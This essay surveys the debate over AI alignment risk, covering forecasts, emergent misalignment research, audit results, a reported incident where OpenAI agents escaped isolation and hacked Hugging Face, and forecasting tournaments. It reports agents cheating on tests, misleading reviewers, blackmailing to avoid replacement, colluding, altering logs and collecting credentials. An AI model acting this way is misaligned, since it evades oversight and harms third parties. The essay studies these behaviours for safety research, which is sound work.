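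This comparison is unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and a researcher might have fixed that after seeing one failed run. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent, but the people's figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

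In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to the situation that matters, where a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. But the difference in ability was small, and Sonnet had spent those hours improving the model's score on the same kind of audit used for the comparison.

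The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of those that cheated just resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored better by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this may not work as well with future models.

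The study supports Christiano's prediction that AI would do useful alignment work before it could take over. It provides much less evidence about the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests can measure, and an agent can't work on a failure nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic found a failure of this kind when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe, and it added tests for that behaviour.

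Chen and colleagues also think slow experiments could hold back alignment research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works by itself for days, so each test of a remedy will take much longer. Progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get, could then outpace progress on alignment even if AI accelerates both.

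### How much time people expect

How hopeful someone is about finding mistakes therefore depends a good deal on when they expect systems that could make a fatal one. Forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its expert panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI arriving before 2100, so the panel's forecasts imply very roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The report's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

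The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is near the other end. His scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over its own development within a few years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months, or grows six- to eightfold in a year. At the faster rate, if AI can complete one-day tasks today, it could complete 64-day tasks two years from now.

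Other forecasts fall between these or are shorter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to AGI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. In June, Hinton told Fortune (2026) that AI might not match Einstein in the next few years but probably would within twenty.

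Different definitions of AGI explain part of this spread. But the RAND review found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often disagree about timelines and risk. They disagree, for example, about what happens once AI can do AI research.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to colleague to independent researcher. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

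The 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviewers invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on self-improving AI, and recruited ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. The reasons participants gave are more useful. One professor expected that once human researchers slowed the work down, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use. If companies do this, fewer outsiders would be able to notice problems.

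A year later, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in a public warning about the same possibility, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026). Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, who had helped describe the circling boat ten years earlier and later co-founded Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* sets out their argument. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. Because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These systems would build better successors, enlarging the workforce again, and years of progress might then take months or less.

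Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems did 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The RAND review suggests that forecasters who expect AGI late should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. At that rate of increase, AI would soon reach the threshold, though the two measures may not match exactly.

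Researchers warning of a possible intelligence explosion acknowledge that a shortage of hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They still want governments to prepare, and they propose auditors inside AI companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the power to stop high-stakes experiments.

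In his mathematical analysis *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that the most extreme form of intelligence explosion, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching that extreme. Much depends on the generation time, the time it takes for one round of AI building better AI.

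Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes six months to build. If every generation takes six months, capability grows fourfold a year. If each takes half as long as the one before, the times are six months, three months, a month and a half and so on, which never add up to more than twelve months, so in theory infinitely many generations fit into one year. But if training and testing always take at least a month, growth eventually settles at one doubling a month, which is very fast but never makes capability infinite.

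The generation time is also roughly how long people have to find a system's faults before its successor replaces it. Christiano hopes that AI will speed up alignment research along with everything else. That is reasonable for writing code and running short experiments, but less so where people must read the results, tests need months of real use, or a parliament has to pass a law.

### Too hard, or too little time

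In his reply, Christiano says the one-chance problem makes it vastly harder for institutions to apply a solution but has a much smaller effect on the scientific problem of finding one. Companies can sell useful AI systems without having solved alignment, so nothing forces them to stop before building dangerous ones. He also rejects the idea that safety requires one pivotal act. He thinks aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing research and convincing people that the risk is real, and that ordinary government policy is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive.

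What would give pessimists hope depends on whether they doubt the science or the institutions. If someone thinks alignment needs five years of work and expects superintelligence in three, a two-year delay would help a lot, and a slowdown like the one Dario Amodei called for in September 2026 might be enough. Two more years would make little difference if the work needs thirty. Someone who thinks the solution will be ready in time, but that companies will skip it to stay ahead of each other, would be reassured more by enforcement than by delay. A delay wouldn't give researchers a second critical try, so it would satisfy Yudkowsky only if they used it to become much surer of getting the first one right.

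"Thirty years" here assumes research at human speed. If AI could do alignment research ten times as fast and people could trust the results, the same work would take three years. Estimates of how well automated research will work can therefore make people much more or less hopeful. An optimist may think an intelligence explosion would supply most of the labour that alignment needs, while a pessimist expects it to produce a great deal of convincing work that nobody has time to check.

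Christiano's 2026 warnings sound more alarmed, but his view of the science may not have changed. In his 2022 reply, he had already written that he once thought humanity had an even chance of rising to the challenge, and that its response to COVID had made him less confident.

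## How the same findings are read as good and bad news

Optimists and pessimists about alignment often cite the same results. Since early 2025, researchers have found that a small amount of bad training can worsen a model's behaviour in general, that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that newer models misbehave less in some tests. People have drawn both hope and alarm from each of these findings, and from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

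### Bad code and bad character

Jan Betley and his colleagues made the first discovery by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model a little more. The new examples were code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user.

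Nature Asia reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code over 80 percent of the time, as it had been trained to do. But it also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. These included violent advice and the suggestion that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they found it in other companies' models too.

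A pessimist will notice that nobody set out to cause this. Developers adjust models all the time, and if they can't predict the side effects of a small change, they can't rule out that a well-meant one will do damage. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a mature science of alignment that can predict such effects. Later work surveyed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* suggests that making a model misbehave in general is easier than making it misbehave at only one task.

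One variation on the experiment is more encouraging. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same work by Betley et al., found that the effect disappeared when the insecure code came with a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. The model therefore seems to pick up what the code implies about the kind of assistant that would write it, rather than being harmed by the code itself. If bad examples worsen all of a model's behaviour because it has some general notion of good and bad conduct, good examples might improve all of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives both views in consecutive sentences, saying that the effect offers bad actors an easy way to corrupt a model and that understanding it could help models learn safety features that generalise well.

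Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for this notion inside four models with public weights. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks up a model's internal activity into "features" that researchers can try to label. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model misbehave up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting one feature could bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

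An optimist can conclude that the model is imitating fictional villains, and that researchers can find that character, or persona, and suppress it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that this problem is manageable, but he thinks it is the easy version. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls the misbehaviour seen so far over the top and traces behaviour such as blackmail to fiction about AI. Training favours whichever persona does best at the task. A weak model does badly when it tries to act like a superintelligence, so training selects against that persona, but a strong model might do it well. Hubinger fears that some superintelligent personas will be misaligned and much better at hiding it.

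Adrià, a commenter on Hubinger's essay, doubts this because the training data contain no real superintelligence to imitate. He expects a model that tries to imitate one to produce clever-sounding nonsense. Hubinger replied that developers will apply a lot of training pressure, and that the shift towards more capable personas will probably be gradual.

Researchers could test these views by predicting, before each round of fine-tuning, how far good or bad behaviour will spread, and then checking their predictions on several generations of models. Reliable predictions would be good news even if some of the effects were bad.

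### Better scores, and whether to believe them

Hubinger's colleague Jan Leike became more hopeful during 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says he had been nervous about the growing use of reinforcement learning because, on some theories, it produces agents that pick up unwanted goals and learn to hide them. The models of early 2025 seemed to confirm his concern. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike wrote his colleagues a worried memo, which he now says didn't age well.

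Anthropic's main measure is automated auditing. One AI puts the model into an invented situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. The rate of "agentic misalignment", which includes behaviour such as blackmail, fell to "essentially 0" in tests of Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January. The remedy was fairly simple: examples of good behaviour, practice scenarios and artificial data for the system that scores answers.

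The obvious worry is that the newer models have learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic investigated this by examining a model's internal workings. It found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. If test awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, reducing it should have exposed that behaviour. Leike's best guess is therefore that awareness has a small effect compared with the progress Anthropic has made. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

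This is better evidence than a low score alone, though it concerns one model and comes from the company that sells it. Hubinger expects behavioural tests to become less informative as models get better at recognising them. He has more hope for examining models' internals, because a more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test but isn't obviously better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. He would also test models on records of real work inside AI companies, which look less like a test, although he thinks models will eventually recognise those too.

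Other measurements from 2026 look worse. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR couldn't confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it tried to cheat so often. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models". This doesn't necessarily contradict Leike, who was writing about earlier models and a different kind of test. Audits mostly test whether a model will do something wicked in a made-up story. METR gives models long, hard tasks on which cheating is the easiest way to succeed, and a model could refuse to commit blackmail in every audit scenario and still cheat on those tasks.

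Danger can also grow while the rate of misbehavior falls. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often but people use it a hundred times as much, there will be ten times as many incidents, and a more capable model can do more harm in each. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

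How reassuring good audit scores are depends on whether they predict what happens afterwards. Anthropic's checks have already missed the problem behind its cybersecurity incidents. Researchers can also test auditors by building "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted fault, and seeing whether the auditors find it. Hubinger thinks this is one of the best ways to prepare for faults that nobody planted.

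### The break-in at Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI reduced their safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

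Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within hours they had found a way to cheat, but they feared the scorer would reject the result. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan in July that the models had stuck to the goal they were given and pursued it in an unexpected way. He saw no sign that they were scheming or trying to mislead their users. According to *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, one commentator called the models "means-misaligned" rather than "ends-misaligned", and the researcher Herbie Bradley argued that cheating on a test doesn't imply anything as dangerous as instrumental convergence.

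The August investigations support this only in part. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to disguise their cheating and alter records of their actions, though they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. That looks much like instrumental convergence, even if the final aim was only to pass a test. The pessimists' argument doesn't require a sinister final aim, and Russell's coffee-fetching robot is also misaligned only in its means.

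The test itself was partly to blame. The blogger David Spies points out that many of its puzzles had several solutions but only one was accepted, and the models weren't told which. Some puzzles may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198.

But ordinary work also includes many badly explained and impossible tasks. OpenAI also found that complicated cheating became more frequent during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that training then reinforced it. If a model's training exercises have the same flaws as this test, the model will learn that cheating is rewarded.

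People also disagreed about what to make of the limited damage. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen, who found it reassuring. He compares Cowen to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The patient has learned that the illness is real, and everybody knows that cancers grow. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a mild first case as typical, but it is less convincing as an argument that things will get worse, because optimists agree that AI systems will get better at hacking but expect developers to get better at aligning them too.

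### The crash-test argument

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, thinks people are too alarmed by such incidents. In *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* (2026), he imagines engineers removing a car's seat belts, airbags and automatic brakes before testing it, and the public concluding from the broken dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He says most of the more worrying AI incidents resemble this, though he agrees there are some reasons for concern.

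Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a similar but narrower point. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case their behaviour can't show that such training fails. He wasn't sure the training would have prevented the attack, but he was afraid that people worried about AI would claim too much and look foolish later. Alexander found the caution useful but noted that Shlegeris was guessing. At that point OpenAI had said only that it had switched off the filters that stop models from doing dangerous hacking.

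According to the later investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, so the attack wasn't entirely the work of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. We would need to know how many of the agents ran on Sol to tell whether it was less likely to take part than the experimental model.

The crash-test comparison has a more basic problem. OpenAI had removed some safeguards but left in place the barrier meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got through it and damaged someone else's property, as if a car in a crash test had driven out through the wall of the test hall.

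A more capable AI system may look for weaknesses in its safeguards and find some that a less capable one would miss, whereas a seat belt works the same way however good the engine is. This is why Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, says better safeguards won't be enough if models keep improving. He thinks developers have to fix the training so that models stop trying to get around their safeguards, and that nobody knows how to do this.

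Hanania is right that such tests are worth running. Beth Barnes of METR credited OpenAI for testing models that rarely refuse, since a company that wanted to avoid trouble could skip them and report that it had found nothing alarming. She also praised it for not training its models against monitors that read their written reasoning. Such training would probably have reduced the visible misbehaviour, but it might have taught the models to keep bad intentions out of what they write.

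OpenAI could settle much of this by running the same hacking test on two copies of a model, only one of which has had full alignment training, with the filters off for both and much better isolation. The Decoder reports that METR wants a broader effort in which companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers, to establish what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them.

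### Leike and Hubinger

Leike and Hubinger work at the same company and know the same models, and Leike commented on Hubinger's essay before it came out. They agree on most of the facts. Both think current models are fairly well aligned, and that this was the easy part because people can still read what a model does and see whether it is wrong. Both say nobody knows how to align systems whose work people can't follow, and both want to use AI to do much of the research on that problem.

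Hubinger uses a scale from Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, on which alignment could be about as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine and expects them to succeed. He doesn't think the evidence so far rules out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

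They disagree about whether the dangerous kind of training has started. Leike had feared that large-scale reinforcement learning would produce deceptive agents. Companies scaled it up and the agents did misbehave, but fairly simple measures corrected them. He regards this as solid evidence that alignment can keep up, though he acknowledges that the scaling is far from finished.

Hubinger thinks the experiment hasn't really begun. He is most afraid of training on long tasks that affect the real world, such as running a business for profit. A system that does well at these must acquire money and influence and stay in operation, so training rewards the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about. He expects that enough of this training would produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, and thinks most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes those goals. Training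 that rewards results would then no longer correct the agent. He wrote that, at the end of 2025, companies had done very little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

Leike and Hubinger also differ on how much help to expect from AI. Leike thinks researchers only have to align a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that their expertise will let them check its work. He reports that during 2025 Claude took over nearly all of the code writing and most of the reading of transcripts. Hubinger calls using AI for alignment research a very good plan, but points out that developers may have to solve some of the hard problems just to make the model trustworthy, and that in a race they may not have time to wait for its results. He also worries that a model could sabotage an experiment with a change so simple, such as flipping a plus to a minus, that it wouldn't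 need to mention it in its written reasoning.

Neither Leike nor Hubinger thinks the outcome is settled. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, believes that risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and serious investment. Leike and Hubinger could probably both accept that, and agree on what their colleagues should do next.

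### What would refute the pessimists

Optimists can object to Hubinger's view, as they do to Soares's, that nothing could refute it.

A simple calculation shows what is right about this complaint. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely: that alignment is fairly easy, and that it fails only in systems far more capable than today's. The chance of well-behaved models in 2026 is 95 percent under the first theory and 90 percent under the second. If the models do behave well, her confidence in the first theory should rise from 50 percent to about 51, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51. But if the chance under the second theory had been only 30 percent, her confidence in the first should rise to 76 percent.

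How people read the findings therefore depends a great deal on what pessimists predicted beforehand. Adrià, the commenter who doubted Hubinger's personas, says the older theory of doom made predictions that have failed. By his account, it predicted that AI would pass through the range of human intelligence in minutes, but he expects this to take 5 to 20 years. It also predicted that an AI would be a ruthless optimiser, but the systems people actually built seem much more like a crowd of humans. He thinks everybody should therefore trust the rest of the theory less.

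Hubinger could accept most of this, because he doesn't expect a sudden leap to a model that can take over the world. He worries instead that a misaligned model that helps design its successor could align the successor to itself rather than to people, and leave the takeover to some later generation.

He has also lowered one of his estimates in response to good news. Early in 2024 he estimated how likely each of three ways for a model's goals to go wrong was to become a catastrophic problem: 5 to 10 percent for misalignment that arises just from learning to predict text, 10 to 15 percent for training that accidentally selects a bad persona, and 20 to 25 percent for long tasks in the real world. He has since cut the first, which already worried him least, to between 1 and 5 percent, because bigger models kept behaving as he and his co-authors had predicted in 2023. If the three are independent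 and the other two estimates haven't changed, the chance that at least one occurs has fallen from 32–43 percent to 29–39 percent.

This is a fair reply to the charge. If an engineer predicts that a bridge will hold five tonnes but collapse under fifty, driving a small van across it doesn't refute her. But she does have to say what load would make it collapse. Hubinger comes close to doing the equivalent, since he says which kind of training should produce the failure. If companies did a lot of that training, and careful inspection of the models' behaviour and internals found no pretence of alignment, his main argument would be seriously weakened. He wants researchers to try a small version of this now, with model organisms.

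The charge has more force against people who give good behaviour no weight at all. Hubinger had written that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average human would want, it would be close, and he would probably pick Claude. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, answered that Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to that. He compared Hubinger to early AI researchers who were very impressed by a simple program that found patterns in numbers. He believes the kind and thoughtful Claude is a character that the underlying system plays, and that the system's actual preferences, followed to their conclusion, would share nothing with humane ones. No amount of good conduct could change his mind, because a system that played the character well would behave the same way. Evidence from inside the model might change it, if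 interpretability researchers ever learn to distinguish the system's actual preferences from those of the character it plays.

Optimists should answer the same question, and Adrià did. He said it would be bad news for his view if values drifted from each generation of models to the next, if progress kept accelerating, or if models that seemed aligned produced false safety research and left no trace in their reasoning. He hopes each aligned model can help people align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter.

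Hubinger thinks the steps from one model to the next will get bigger, because AI capability is growing exponentially. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, replied that whether they grow depends on the units. If models progress from one-hour tasks to two-, four- and eight-hour tasks, the steps grow in hours, but each is still one doubling. Suppose the older model completes one-hour tasks half the time. It will complete a two-hour task made of two such parts a quarter of the time, and its successor will complete it half the time. The same comparison holds at every doubling, so in this sense the successor's lead never grows. Hubinger answered that supervising a smarter system may not be a task anyone can divide into parts.

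Adrià cited a study in which people with little expertise, working with an AI assistant, did better than either the people or the AI did alone. He took it as a sign that weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems. Another commenter thought it had worked because the people and the AI of that time were good at different things, and that this won't help once AI is better at everything. The test that matters is whether people working with a trusted older model can reliably catch a newer one that is better than both of them. Adrià suggested that Claude 3 Opus might now be good enough to serve as the older model.

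## Why debate, reading and shared data change few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice asked people who disagreed about the danger from AI to debate it. Hardly anybody changed their mind either time.

The first attempt was a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They estimated the chances of various disasters, discussed them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months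 of discussion didn't materially change either group's estimates.

Several participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They had argued in written threads. One participant, who described their team as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten nearly everything and had to rely on notes. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

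Karger and colleagues suspect that disagreement persists because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think, and can do this more freely when nobody will be able to check the forecast for decades. In the tournament, those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. The overestimate suggests a bias. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks only far more capable systems are dangerous would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

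### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its second attempt to give argument a better chance of changing minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that recruited 22 people for April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their reasoning well. Nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

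The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them later questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

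| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
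| Year in which AI has replaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Argument seems to have produced very little of the apparent slight convergence in the first two rows. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three gave the same reason, that politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously than expected just after GPT-4 came out. A fourth had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. The study didn't count a takeover as a catastrophe unless humanity died out or collapsed for at least a million years, so this person may have been just as worried as before. The sixth gave no explanation.

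Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median estimate rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so there is little evidence that they moved towards the other side.

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. At the end of the study, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants could explain that many unlikely things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why competition might make companies careless. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause, though they allow that a deeper kind of understanding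 may take longer to reach. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

Estimates also varied widely within each group. At the start, the sceptics' ranged from one in a billion to 3 percent, and the concerned group's from 4 to 65 percent. The most worried sceptic was therefore closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to some of the other sceptics.

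### What would change their minds

Much of the project was a search for cruxes that people could check by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened.

One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 percent. If there were such a finding, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If there were none, the concerned group would become a little less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the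 answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 percent.

Arithmetic limits how much any single question can be expected to change an estimate, which helps explain why two months' work seems to have achieved so little. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some event would raise it to 1 percent. That possibility alone contributes 0.2 × 1 percent, or 0.2 percent, so her estimate should already be at least 0.2 percent. To be consistent, she must either expect only small changes or give large ones a very low probability. Participants also never said what they would think if several of the events happened together, which might move them much further than any single one.

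Some popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from whether American economic growth averaged more than 4 percent until 2030 or whether the government required tests of AI models before release.

Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about its own peers. If highly respected alignment researchers changed their minds about the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, and if they didn't, it would be 32 percent. The median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.1 percent either way, but it would rise to 1 percent if superforecasters as a group changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect their peers to change their minds only for a good reason. It could also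 be conformity, and the study's results don't show which is right.

People can also agree on a crux in advance and then disagree about whether it has happened. If the crux is whether an AI resists being shut down, someone who already expects dangerous AI may picture a machine defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a minor case that only technically meets the definition. The sceptics of 2023 had asked for real demonstrations of AI seeking power, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, people disagreed in much this way about whether it counted as one.

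### When, and which claim needs proof

The two groups disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it would, as the lower half of the table shows. They gave almost the same probability to very powerful AI by 2100. Over the next thousand years, they gave similar probabilities to a set of outcomes that included extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it fairly evenly over the whole period.

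Several sceptics objected to being treated as unconcerned. One said that a 1 percent risk was high, and another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. Two people can therefore give very different probabilities and still agree about what to do.

The remaining disagreement seems to depend on assumptions that nobody can check by 2030, such as whether the better precedent is the extinction of less intelligent species or the usual slowness of change. In Vox's account of the study, this is largely a dispute about the burden of proof. Both groups agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Sceptics think it is the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other group thinks it is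 the claim that people would survive alongside something cleverer than they are.

The concerned participants were also prepared to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. More discussion won't easily settle this, because someone who distrusts long arguments has little reason to be persuaded by another one.

### Who saw the progress coming

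A record of correct predictions might persuade people where argument fails. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' forecasts with the answers known in 2025, which covered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

Both groups had underestimated AI. Language models did much better than either expected on three benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across all four results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

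This favours the more worried group only slightly, because the four results depend on the same general advance in language models and so aren't independent tests. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps some of the experts expect technology in general to move fast, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

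The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue. So we can't use these results to tell whose estimate for 2100 deserves the most trust. The next large batch of answers will be known in 2030, which will be too late to help if those who expect superintelligence within a few years are right.

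### Whether sceptics know the arguments

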